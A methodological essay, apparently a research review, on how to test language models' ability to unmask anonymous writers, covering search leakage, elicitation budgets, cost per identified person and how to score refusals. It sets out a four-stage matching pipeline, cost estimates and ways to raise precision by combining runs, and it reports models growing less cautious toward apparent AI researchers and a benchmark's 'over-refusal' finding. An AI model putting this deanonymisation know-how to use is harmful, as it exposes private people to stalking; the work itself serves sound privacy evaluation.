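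Models with the same search limit can benefit from it unequally, depending on how many rounds they search in. A model that sends its queries one at a time might find an employer in its second search and the employer's staff list in its third, while a model that sends ten queries at once cannot use the result of one to write the next. Some of Wen and Li's configurations sent all their queries in a single round. It is reasonable to count that against those configurations, since they chose to search that way, but readers need to know the number of rounds to understand why a model with the same allowance did worse.

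### Pages that give the answer away

In many tests the correct answer is on a public web page, because the testers found it there. Wen and Li therefore removed every search result from r/IAmA, the forum where they had found their subjects, before the model could see it. Without the block, a model could have found the post in which the interviewee gave their name, and its score would have depended on how well the search tool, Tavily, indexes Reddit.

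Blocking Reddit may not be enough, since other sites copy and quote its posts. Testers can search for each target's original post and block any copies they find. When the text comes from a public dataset, they should also block the dataset's page and articles about it. When Wen and Li tried Anthropic's real interviews, their model often found these pages instead of a person.

Testers face a harder decision about whether to block the pages they used to write the text. Wen and Li blocked only r/IAmA, so the models could still find the websites that had supplied each interviewee's details. This seems right, because a real attacker would look for these pages. Blocking them all would have made many targets impossible to find.

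Blocking a page from search doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training. A model may have been trained on the original r/IAmA posts, and its score without search would then include people it identified from the same pages the tester took the answers from. Desai and colleagues reduced this risk by using texts that the model could not have been trained on. Some were confidential reviews, and the others appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. A model could still identify the writer from older work in its training data, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

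If a test uses the exact words of public Reddit comments, a model with web search can also look up a sentence and read the username off the page. Desai and colleagues could safely use exact comments because their models had no search tool. Repeating their Reddit test with web search would make the task much easier. Their confidential reviews would be safer to use with web search, since nobody had published them.

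If the model is given a summary, as Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent was, it has no exact sentence to look up. But a summary also removes most of the writer's style, and its content depends on which details the summarising model keeps. Wen and Li avoided both problems because their interviews were new and had never been online, so the models could read them in full. Testers who have to use exact public text can first search the web for a few phrases from each item and leave out any item whose source comes up.

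### When the software reveals the tester

A model can also get a name from the software used to access it. In an early run, Desai and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers, to ask Claude who had written a text. The writer was the owner of the account they were using, and Claude's answer included that person's email address. A tester who saw only the correct name might have concluded that Claude had recognised the writing.

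The researchers then ran nearly all their tests of human authorship through an *API*, which lets programs connect to the model directly and does not add personal account details. They used Claude Code for a few cheaper runs in which the account holder's identity was unlikely to matter. When they used Claude Code in another part of the study, they switched off all tools and user settings and replaced its built-in instructions with their own.

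The danger is greatest when people test a model on their own writing, because any leak then points to the right answer. Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified her as the author of a 125-word passage when she had switched off the chat app's memory and used its incognito mode. She then got the same answer through the API and from a friend's computer, which is a particularly good check because a leak from his account should have pointed the model towards him. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that the model also identified him reliably after he had cleared his custom instructions and changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor". These are informal tests of one writer each, so they don't measure how often a model succeeds, but their precautions would improve many larger studies.

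A leak of the tester's identity can distort a test even when the tester wrote none of the texts. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that some models were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user seemed to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations. Many of the people who run deanonymisation tests fit that description. A model that recognised them might help where it would have refused a stranger, and the testers would then overestimate how readily it helps ordinary users.

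Testers can look for such effects by having someone unconnected to the project run a sample of the targets from a new account. If the results differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the software is probably passing the model information about the user.

### Live web or frozen collection?

The main argument for letting the model search the live web is that attackers can search it too. The live web is up to date, and it includes local news reports, conference programmes and club newsletters that no tester would think to save but that might identify someone. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a frozen collection of web pages to replace commercial search engines in tests, and lists poor coverage of new and time-sensitive material among its limitations. This is a weakness in a test of identification because people change jobs and move house.

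Results from the live web are hard to repeat, because pages change and search companies alter how they rank them. *ScholarGym* (2026), a test of how well models gather academic literature, cites earlier findings that such changes can hide whether methods are improving. It also cites a report that many failures in live tests are caused by websites blocking automated visitors or pages taking too long to load. A tester who sees only the final answer would count these as failures by the model.

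The model also adds variation. Wen and Li found that it wrote different queries each time they ran it on the same real interview, and could name a different person, especially when the interviewee had a common kind of job. Testers can measure this variation by running every target several times in the same week and reporting the spread, as *LifeSearch* does. If they rerun some of the targets months later with an unchanged model and the results move by more than that spread, the web or the search service has probably changed.

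*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) argues that a test that uses live search can compare complete systems at a given moment but reveals little about the models inside them, because search services keep changing and their workings are not public. It therefore uses a fixed collection of documents. For each question, the collection includes documents that people have checked as evidence for the answer and others that look relevant but don't contain it. In a deanonymisation test, the misleading documents would be pages about people with similar jobs in the same city. The testers would also know which targets had a page in the collection, and so would know the base rate exactly.

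Testers who give the model a collection of pages would, however, be setting the difficulty themselves. A model will find a target easily if the collection includes her staff page and nobody who resembles her, and will have to rely on memory if the collection has no page about her. Lermen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a site's active users as the pool of candidates instead of choosing the incorrect candidates by hand. That works for matching accounts on one site but is much harder to do for the whole web.

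Freezing personal pages also creates a privacy problem that freezing pages on most other subjects doesn't. A collection of pages chosen because they identify particular people would be useful to a stalker, and it would preserve pages that their owners later deleted, so researchers can't just publish it. They could keep it on their own server and let other teams send models there for testing, much as Wen and Li plan to do with their interviews. Some results would still not be repeatable, because companies update and withdraw their models.

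The live web is better for estimating the danger to real people, and a frozen collection is better for ranking models. Testers should nearly always include a run without tools as well, because it takes little effort and helps them interpret the results of either test.

### Keeping a record of live searches

Nobody can repeat a live test exactly, but testers can keep a record that lets others check it. For each target, the record should contain:

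- the date, the exact version of the model, and the search service with its settings
- everything the model received at the start, including instructions added by the software
- every query, in order, with the round in which the model sent it
- the addresses and text of the results that reached the model
- the results that the testers blocked, and the pages that failed to load
- the final answer.

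The text of the results is essential because a page may change before an auditor visits it. The saved text shows whether the model retrieved a copy of the blocked page or found the answer by searching for an exact sentence. The order of the queries shows whether the model discovered a name or already had it. Load errors show which failures the website caused, and the starting instructions would show whether they leaked an email address.

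Testers can keep such a record only if they can see what the model receives. A search tool built into a company's product may not show them everything it passed to the model. In Wen and Li's set-up, every search went through the researchers' own software, which forwarded each model's queries to Tavily and returned the results.

A second team can also give the saved pages to a different model and see whether it reaches the same name. This repeats only part of the test, because the new model might have searched for something else and found pages that nobody saved. The records will contain real names and the evidence linking them to private writing, so testers should publish the totals and show the records only to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential.

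## How much prompting and computing should the model get?

Two teams can test the same model on the same accounts, with the same search engine, and report very different success rates. One team may have written a short instruction and run it once, while the other spent a month building software around the model and let it think for much longer. Testers therefore need a rule for setting the *elicitation budget*, the stated limit on prompting, software development and computing. Three rules are defensible: a fixed simple prompt for every model, an equal budget for every model, or best effort on each model until its score stops rising.

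### What each rule can show

A fixed simple prompt costs little to run, is easy to repeat and is close to what a curious person with a chatbot would do. Desai and colleagues more or less used one. A high score is strong evidence that the model has the ability. When simply asked, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewers of 55% of the conference reviews in their test, so it clearly can identify reviewers. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it may have needed a better prompt, a tool or more time to think.

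A prompt can also suit one model better than another. In a different part of their study, Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas. Asking for an explanation along with the verdict raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol by more than 10 percentage points on one kind of text. A team that left out this request would have underestimated Sol, even though it gave every model the same prompt.

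With an equal budget, each model gets the same amount of money, computing or attempts, and the testers can adapt the prompt to each model. The result shows which model achieves more with those resources. The result depends on which resource the testers hold equal, since a cheap model can make many more attempts per dollar than an expensive one.

In a best-effort test, the testers look for the prompts, tools and settings that work best for each model, and stop when further work no longer helps. This gives the best estimate of what a determined attacker could do, though it is still a lower bound. Testers can use the results to rank models only if they worked equally hard on each one.

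### Why a low score proves so little

Testing with a weak method can greatly understate the danger. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 99% precision, they found about ten times as many people by adding reasoning by language models as they did by ranking on similarity alone. A tester who had tried only the ranking might have concluded that these accounts were fairly safe.

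Small weaknesses in elicitation can also compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine aspects of a test, such as the tools and the reasoning setting. If each independently preserves 95% of a model's full performance, the model shows 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what it can do. If each preserves 90%, it shows 39%. In practice the aspects aren't independent, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so these figures are only illustrative.

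Readers often can't tell how much elicitation a published result involved. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Among full texts on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test. They estimated that 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

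The audit also found that the typical paper tests an outdated model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, the researchers had to estimate when most of the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The researchers didn't repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions a better model or prompt would have changed.

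### What evaluators and developers recommend

Gringras and Salahshoor summarise warnings about this problem from three organisations that test AI for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research observed in 2024 that models which fail a task without tools or supporting software often succeed once they have them. METR found that, on certain tasks that require a model to act on its own, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. The UK's AI Security Institute treats any single result as a snapshot and looks at the trend across models and methods of elicitation.

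Some AI companies make commitments about elicitation in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was how well a company supported the claim that its elicitation was thorough enough. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they accepted that testers should match what a realistic attacker could do and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. Five companies scored zero.

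These scores measure what the companies wrote rather than what they did, and the frameworks mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The principle of matching a realistic attacker applies just as well to deanonymisation, though the attackers differ. A realistic attacker could be a jealous former partner with a chatbot subscription, which justifies a test with a simple prompt, or a government with a team of programmers, which justifies best effort. Testers should therefore say which attacker they mean.

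### A four-stage pipeline

Lermen and colleagues built their matching system in four stages, which makes it possible to see where some of the improvement came from.

1. **Extract.** A language model turns each Hacker News user's posts into a short biographical profile, and another summary covers each LinkedIn page.
2. **Search.** The system converts every profile into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 Hacker News profiles closest to each LinkedIn profile.
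3. **Reason.** A cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, picks the likeliest of the 100 or abstains. A more capable model, GPT-5.2, then checks that one choice.
4. **Calibrate.** GPT-5.2 rates its confidence in the match, and the system gives a name only if the rating is above a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes the answers more reliable but reduces their number.

The researchers ran the checking step with GPT-5.2 at low and high *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The table gives the share of the 987 LinkedIn users whose Hacker News accounts they found, at three levels of precision.

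| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Extraction and search together already did far better than an older method adapted from the Netflix Prize attack, which found 0.1%. These figures don't show how much extraction contributed, because the researchers didn't compare the system with a version that searched the raw posts.

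Adding the reasoning stage doubled the share found at 90% precision and multiplied it by at least eight at 99%. Part of that gain came from better calibration. With search alone, the system based its confidence on how much closer the top profile was than the second, but with reasoning added, it used GPT-5.2's own confidence rating. The table's figures therefore combine improvements in choosing matches and in estimating how likely each match is to be correct.

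The experiment that split Reddit users' histories by time separates the steps of the attack more clearly. Search placed the right account among the top 15 for about 80% of users, but often not first. A model then chose from those 15, which recovered many of the matches that search hadn't ranked first. Finally, a smaller model compared the proposed matches two at a time, over 15 rounds, and ranked them by plausibility. Choosing and ranking together doubled the share of users found at 99% precision, to about a third. The ranking works only when an attacker has many targets to compare, so someone looking for one person couldn't use it.

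Extra computing of this kind doesn't always help. The researchers tried the same ranking on Reddit users' film reviews, and the share of matches found at 90% precision fell from 8.7% to 3.6%. GPT-5.2 had already rated those matches at high effort, and the ranking replaced its ratings with the judgments of a weaker model.

### How much extra thinking helps

Low and high effort did equally well on the LinkedIn profiles at 90% precision, but at 99% precision high effort had 9 percentage points higher recall. The most likely explanation is that most correct matches are easy to confirm, and extra thinking mainly helps to reject the few wrong ones that look convincing. The system can make 60 mistakes in finding about 540 people at 90% precision, but only four or five in finding 445 at 99%. The 99% figures are somewhat fragile, because one or two more high-confidence mistakes would force a stricter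 cut-off and could lower recall noticeably.

The comparison also covers only the final check. Grok 4.1 Fast chose the candidate in both conditions. If it chose the wrong person, GPT-5.2 could reject the match but couldn't find the right one. More effort at the earlier stages might have helped more, or it might not have helped at all.

Other experiments found larger effects. The first four rows of this table give recall at a fixed precision, and the rest give the share of targets the model identified correctly, so figures are comparable only within a row.

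| Test | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | GPT-5.2 | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film reviews, 90% precision | GPT-5.2 | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Reddit film reviews, 99% precision | GPT-5.2 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Invented interviews, with web search | GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.9% | 48.1% |
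| Invented interviews, with web search | GPT-5 Mini | 24.8% | 38.7% |
| Reddit comments by slightly familiar users | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8% | 38% |
| Reddit comments by very familiar users | Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 89% |

Wen and Li reported the results on invented interviews, and their records suggest why more effort helped. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-5 Mini almost never searched for the target by name. At high effort it did so in 33.8% of interviews, and the share in which the target's name appeared in its search results rose from 26.6% to 43.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra changed in the same direction. The effort setting therefore affected how the models used the web as well as how long they thought, so a tester who kept it low would also have underestimated how much search could help.

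More effort also raised the share of correct names among GPT-5 Mini's high-confidence answers from 44% to 69%, while Terra's share stayed at about 94%.

Comparing different models can hide the benefit of extra work, because the models also differ in ability. Both times Wen and Li raised the effort of a single model, it improved, but across models more searching didn't go with more accuracy. Their five best configurations had almost equal scores, although two averaged nearly six rounds per interview and the others little more than three, and their average running times ranged from 41 to 258 seconds. GPT-5 Mini at high effort took 127 seconds to reach about the same accuracy as Terra reached in 13 seconds with reasoning switched off.

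The last two rows come from Desai and colleagues, who took 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts and sorted the accounts by how familiar each model said it was with the username. Fable 5.2 identified nearly all the users it knew well at every effort setting. Extra thinking helped most with users it knew slightly, apparently because it could recover facts it had learned only weakly. It identified 8% of unfamiliar users at the highest setting and none at lower settings. The slightly familiar group has only 19 accounts, and the paper gives its final figure as 38% in one place and 44% in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also ran this comparison through Claude Code, where Fable refuses more often, so refusals may have lowered some scores.

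More effort helped the models in Desai and colleagues' test even though they had only memory to go on. This weakens an argument by Lermen and colleagues, who suggest that because more effort improved their own system's performance, the system must have been reasoning and not just remembering people from its training data.

### When have gains stopped?

The best-effort rule requires testers to recognise when further work has stopped helping, which is easy to misjudge. For the slightly familiar users, Fable's score went from 8.0% at low effort to 6.7% at medium, 18.0% at high and 38.2% at maximum. A tester who stopped at medium would have concluded that longer thinking didn't help. Across all the users Fable knew at least slightly, the first three settings gave 67.5%, 68.9% and 69.8%, which looks like a plateau, but maximum gave 80.2%.

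Testers should therefore try the highest setting available, even if the ones below it made little difference. Prompts and scaffolds have no highest setting, so testers can decide in advance to stop after, say, five substantial changes in a row fail to raise the score by more than it varies between identical runs. That variation can be small in a large test. Desai and colleagues ran Fable five times on 1,258 Reddit comments, and it got between 29.9% and 31.1% right each time. In a test with 33 targets, one lucky guess moves the score by 3 percentage points, so testers might mistake luck for progress, or miss real progress.

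Running models at the same named setting doesn't reliably give them equal effort. Desai and colleagues ran each model at its developer's default, which was high for Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Using defaults is a reasonable way to find out what ordinary users would get, but it doesn't give the models equal budgets. The difference in settings probably had little effect on Fable's lead over Opus, because moving from medium to high effort added less than one point to either model's score on accounts it knew. It added 4.6 points to Argon's score, so the comparison with Argon is less even.

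The same setting name can also mean very different amounts of thinking for different models. In Wen and Li's test, GPT-5.6 Terra at "xhigh" averaged 1,137 *tokens* of thinking per interview, while GPT-5 Mini at "high", a lower setting by name, averaged 8,685. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

### Counting the budget

No single unit captures everything that goes into a result, so testers should report several.

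**Developer hours** cover the time people spent writing prompts, building the scaffold and studying failures. A fair count includes time spent on abandoned versions, because the testers learned from those too. A scaffold that costs $10,000 to build adds $10,000 to the cost of finding one person, but only $1 per person when used to pursue 10,000 people. A stalker would have to borrow such software, while a company that wanted to identify its critics in bulk might be willing to pay for it.

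**Tokens** measure the model's work more directly. Testers should count input, reasoning and output tokens separately, because providers charge different prices for input and output. GPT-5 Mini used about 147,000 input tokens per interview at high effort, compared with 8,500 at its lowest setting. But 72% of the 147,000 were tokens the provider had already processed and stored, which usually cost less to reuse.

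Returns also diminish quickly when measured in tokens. With reasoning off, Terra read about 16,000 tokens per interview and identified 38.9% of the interviewees, or roughly 41,000 tokens for each correct name. At its higher setting, it read 45,000 more tokens per interview and identified a further 9.2% of them, so each additional name took about 490,000 tokens, 12 times as many. That might be too much for someone searching thousands of accounts, but it would hardly deter someone with a single target.

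Evaluators should report both the number of **searches** they allow and the number the model makes, because a limit of ten has no effect on a model that stops after two.

**Attempts** are separate runs on the same target. Testers should state how many they made and how they combined the answers, because the rule for choosing among answers can change the result more than the number of runs does.

**Money** is the easiest unit to relate to a real attacker. At $1 to $4 per attempt and a 67% success rate, Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent cost about $1.50 to $6 for each Hacker News user it named correctly. In general, if each attempt costs *c*, a share π of the targets can be found and the system finds a share *R* of those, then

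cost per correct name = *c* ÷ (π × *R*).

Every target in the Hacker News test had a known owner, so π was 1. If only one account in ten had an owner who could be found and nothing else changed, each correct name would cost about $15 to $60. Even with the same π, the cost rises when people are harder to identify. On the careers forum, where the agent identified 25% of users, each correct name would cost $4 to $16 if each attempt cost the same as on Hacker News. These figures exclude the cost of building the software, collecting the posts and checking whether the names are right.

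A plain prompt can be far cheaper. Desai and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether AI wrote a text at $27 per 1,000 texts. If naming a reviewer costs about the same, Sol's 22% success rate on the conference reviews means each correct name costs around 12 cents. A cheap attack may therefore expose more people per dollar than an elaborate one, even if it misses most of its targets.

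Prices also change, so testers should report the date and the number of tokens alongside the cost. An attack that costs $6 per name today may soon cost much less, even if the model doesn't improve. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks track what models can do but not outside changes such as the falling cost of elicitation.

### When one guess out of many is right

Testers sometimes let a model make several guesses and count a success if any is right. Suppose a model makes ten different guesses for each of 100 accounts, and the right name is among them for 60 accounts. The tester could report a success rate of 60%, but an attacker would have 1,000 names, 940 of them wrong. If she couldn't tell which were right and picked one at random for each account, she would identify about six people.

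The five runs of Fable on Reddit comments show the effect in real data. Each run got about 30% right, and all five were wrong on 63.2% of comments, so at least one was right on the other 36.8%. Reporting 36.8% would raise the score by over 6 points without any improvement in the model.

The increase is smaller than it would be if the runs were independent. Five independent runs, each with a 30.5% chance of success, would have a 1 − 0.695⁵, or about 84%, chance of at least one success. The actual figure is far lower because the model either recognises a writer or doesn't, and asking again rarely changes that. It was right all five times on 92.7% of comments by the users it recognised best, and on 0.4% of comments by users it didn't recognise.

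Repeated attempts can still help an attacker who has a way of choosing among the answers. One way, which doesn't require knowing who wrote any of the comments, is to keep an answer only if every run gives it. Fable gave the same answer in all five runs for 32.6% of comments, and that answer was right for 25% of all comments. An attacker who kept only the unanimous answers would be right about 77% of the time (25 ÷ 32.6), compared with about 30% for a single run, but would have answers for only about a third of the comments.

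A model's own confidence can serve the same purpose. At its higher setting, Terra identified 48.1% of interviewees by Wen and Li's measure, which counts any correct name in a response. But it gave a high-confidence name for only 36.0% of the interviews, and about 94% of those names were correct, so an attacker who trusted only those names would identify roughly a third of the interviewees.

If the model makes several guesses, it is fair to count any correct one as a success when the attacker can easily check each guess. Someone searching for a former colleague's secret account, for example, might recognise the right one from a list of ten. The tester should then make the check part of the test, include the effort it takes in the budget, and count how often it leads to the wrong person.

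### Tuning on one group and testing on another

Anyone who improves a prompt by studying its failures risks fitting it to particular people. A tester might notice that the model keeps missing two amateur beekeepers and add an instruction to check beekeeping clubs' websites. The score would rise, but the prompt would be no better at finding anyone else. Testers should therefore tune the prompt on one group of people and report results from another group they haven't looked at.

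When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit histories by time, they built two separate datasets, used one to develop the system and reported results from the other. For instance, they showed the model 15 candidates because about 80% of the true matches in the first dataset were among the top 15. The proportion was similar in the second dataset.

Testers have to divide the data by person rather than by text. Desai and colleagues' 1,258 Reddit comments came from 860 users, so a random division of the comments would put some users in both groups. If the pool is too small to divide, as with Lermen and colleagues' 33 scientists, testers can tune on a different dataset.

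The confidence cut-off is part of the tuning too. Lermen and colleagues calculated recall at 99% precision by varying the cut-off and checking the model's answers against the correct matches. An attacker doesn't have the correct matches, so she has to choose a cut-off beforehand and may end up with 97% precision, or with fewer names than a better cut-off would have given her. Testers can imitate this by choosing the cut-off on the tuning group, applying it unchanged to the test group and reporting the precision they get.

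To compare models, testers should give each one the same tuning group, developer hours and number of revisions. People will still be better at working with a model they know well, so if one team builds a scaffold for model X and another builds one for model Y, it helps to run both models in both scaffolds. If X wins in both, the ranking is probably sound. If each model wins in its own scaffold, most of the difference came from the tuning.

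Testers should also report every model's results at several budgets, such as a single plain prompt, what an ordinary person might spend, and the most the team can afford. One model may beat another with a plain prompt but fall behind when both get tools and time to think, and testing at a single budget would miss this. If a score is still rising at the largest budget, testers should say so, because a better-funded attacker could probably do better.

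## What if the model refuses or withholds the name?

A tester who checks only for the right name will give the same score of zero to very different responses. The model may decline to identify anyone, or it may search properly and admit that it doesn't know. A page may also fail to load, or the model provider's filter may block the request. A model that can't find someone poses little danger to that person for now, but the same zero could come from a model that can find them and declined to.

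### Different reasons for the same zero

Desai and colleagues counted three of these outcomes separately: blocks by the provider, written refusals, and replies that analysed the text but concluded that its author was "anonymous". Blocks and written refusals made up under 2% of Claude Fable 5.2's responses, yet it named nobody for 6.9% of documents. Most of the difference came from "anonymous" answers, which usually cited a lack of evidence. Only 50 of Fable's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. A tester who treated every missing name as a refusal would have greatly overstated how often the model refused.

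Refusals also depend on the software that connects the tester to the model. Fable gave no answer on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) through Claude Code, but on only 14 (1%) through an API. If those 323 comments were typical of the whole set, using Claude Code instead of the API would have lowered Fable's score from 31% to about 23%.

A provider may also pass a refused request to another model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Opus 4.8 taking over requests that Fable 5 refuses. The researchers found no sign of this in their test, where all 1,945 refused items came back labelled as Fable 5. If a handover does happen, a tester could unknowingly score two models under one name, so the label on every response is worth checking.

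Wen and Li sort responses into four classes: a correct name, a wrong name, a generic description and no candidate. The last class combines refusals with genuine failures to find the person. To separate the two, testers can give the model an answer form with one option for "I could not find this person" and another for "I decline to identify this person". Offering the second option might encourage refusals, so every model should get the same form. Testers also need other evidence to check the model's stated reason, which may be wrong.

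A model's failure to give a name is good evidence of restraint only if the model had the name to give. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited what commercial AI agents reveal from memory. The agents withheld personal information in 69.5% and 68.4% of cases in two settings where they retained some memory of it, and in 85.8% of cases in a third. The researchers warn against reading the higher rate as more refusals, because the agents may no longer have had the information in the third setting.

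### Three ways to count a refusal

Testers can count refusals as failures, leave them out, or report the result both ways. In an invented test of 100 accounts whose owners can all be found, model M refuses 50 requests and correctly names 35 of the other 50 owners. Model N never refuses and correctly names 45 of the 100. M refuses mostly when the target seems to be a private person, so the 50 accounts it attempts are easier than average. N correctly names the owners of 38 of those 50 accounts and 7 of the rest.

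| Accounts counted | Model M | Model N | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, with refusals as failures | 35% | 45% | N |
| Only those each model attempted | 70% | 45% | M |
| Only the 50 that both attempted | 70% | 76% | N |

Leaving out refusals puts M ahead only because M skipped the hard accounts. Comparing the models on the accounts both attempted removes that advantage, but it doesn't show how M would have done on the other 50. If M had attempted every account, it would have named between 35 and 85 owners. Testers should report that range along with the number of refusals.

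A similar reversal occurs in real data from *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models predict what a software environment will do next. *GlobeBench* counted refusals as failures, and Claude Fable 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 by 21.6% to 15.9%. But Fable refused 668 of the 1,632 tasks, while Opus refused 1,044. If refusals are excluded, Opus leads by 44.2% to 36.6%.

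When a model refuses nearly everything, its score is of little use whether refusals are counted as wrong or left out. On a set of 1,122 rare-disease cases, Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115. It scored 0.36%, or four correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong, but would score about 67% on the six responses that could be marked. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a reasoning test, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, several of which were among the hardest in the test. Counting the blocks as failures would give a very low score to a model that may be very capable.

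The headline figure should count refusals as failures if the test is meant to show what an ordinary user would get today. If it is meant to show what the model can do, the headline should be the range, which a developer could narrow by testing a version without the filter. Li found that existing safeguards can be avoided, so a high refusal rate does not show that people are safe from a determined attacker.

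### The same data with three requests

Ko and colleagues counted refusals separately from failed attempts in *InferLink*, their benchmark of paired invented tables with one person in common. They varied three factors:

- **the type of clue** the tables shared, which could be personal traits (such as how often a customer asks for refunds), places and times (such as visits to a restricted area), or a mixture
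- **the request**, which was either an ordinary piece of analysis or an explicit request to find a match
- **what the user knew**, since some explicit requests specified a particular person and others asked for anyone who appeared in both tables.

The table shows how many matches two of the models made in each set of 20 cases.

| Model and type of clue | Ordinary analysis | Find anyone in both tables | Find a specified person |
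|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, personal traits | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| GPT-5, places and times | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| GPT-5, mixture | 0 | 17 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5, personal traits | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Claude 4.5, places and times | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5, mixture | 16 | 20 | 20 |

In Ko and colleagues' tests on personal traits, GPT-5 went from 3 matches out of 20 on an ordinary request to 19 on an explicit one, while Claude 4.5 went from 16 to 20. Their introduction gives Claude's result for the ordinary request and GPT-5's for the explicit one, so a reader who compared the two might conclude that asking outright makes little difference.

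GPT-5 scored low on ordinary analysis because it usually did the analysis without linking the person's two records. No model refused in that condition. A name can therefore also be missing because nobody asked the model to identify anyone, which is neither a refusal nor a failure.

Refusals explain the one case where GPT-5 did worse when the user specified a person. With places and times as clues, it made 18 matches when asked to find anyone and 13 when asked to find a specified person. It refused five of the requests for a specified person and none of the others, which leaves two failed attempts in each set. Ko and colleagues suggest that looking for a particular person by place and time resembles surveillance, which safety training may discourage more strongly, but five refusals are too few to establish this.

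The third model, o4-mini, also made 13 matches in one set of 20, when asked to find anyone from personal traits. It refused none of those requests, so all seven misses were failures to find the right person, which a better prompt might have reduced. GPT-5 had the same score, but most of its misses were refusals.

A model can also refuse and make the match in the same conversation. When asked to find anyone from a mixture of clues, Claude made the match in all 20 cases but also refused in one. Ko and colleagues counted a match at any point in the conversation, so Claude presumably refused at one point and gave the answer at another. A tester who read only the last message could have missed the match.

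### What a privacy instruction changes

Ko and colleagues also ran the benchmark with a system prompt, an instruction given to the model before the user's request, that prohibited linking people across the tables. On ordinary analysis tasks, Claude's matching rate fell from 77% to 7%, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user specified a person, the matching rate fell from 98% to 3%, but the task-completion score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. The researchers call this over-refusal. That label seems partly unfair, since the user had asked Claude to find someone and the system prompt prohibited it.

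Wen and Li tried a similar instruction on the 143 invented interviews they had used to test altered text. Average accuracy across the same 12 model configurations, 11 of which could search the web, fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any alteration produced.

The 75.1% is not comparable with scores on the full set of 822 interviews, because Wen and Li drew the 143 interviews it covers only from those that at least one of the 12 configurations had solved. They grouped these by how many configurations had solved them and sampled from each group. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort setting scored 48.1% on the full set and 95.1% on the 143. The fall from 75.1% to 21.6% is still a fair comparison, because both averages cover the same interviews.

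The average also hides large differences between models. The last column of this table shows how often the interviewee's name appeared in the search results while the privacy instruction was in force.

| Configuration | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Interviews where it named anyone | Name in search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 0% | 4 of 143 | 62% |
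| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1% | 0% | 0 of 143 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, reasoning off | 86.0% | 13.3% | 19 of 143 | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 84.6% | 11.2% | 51 of 143 | 69% |
| GPT-5 Mini, lowest effort | 61.5% | 58.0% | 132 of 143 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 72 of 143 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 139 of 143 | 57% |

The instruction almost reversed the ranking. Llama 4 Maverick was one of the weakest configurations without the instruction and one of the most successful with it, because the model kept naming people. Extra reasoning, which usually raises scores, lowered them for both GPT models, apparently by making the models follow the instruction more closely.

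The two configurations that scored zero look equally safe if the tester reads only their answers. Terra at its highest effort mostly returned an empty list and seldom retrieved the interviewee's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview retrieved the name in 62% of interviews, but usually described the identifying evidence and withheld the name. It named someone in four interviews and was wrong each time.

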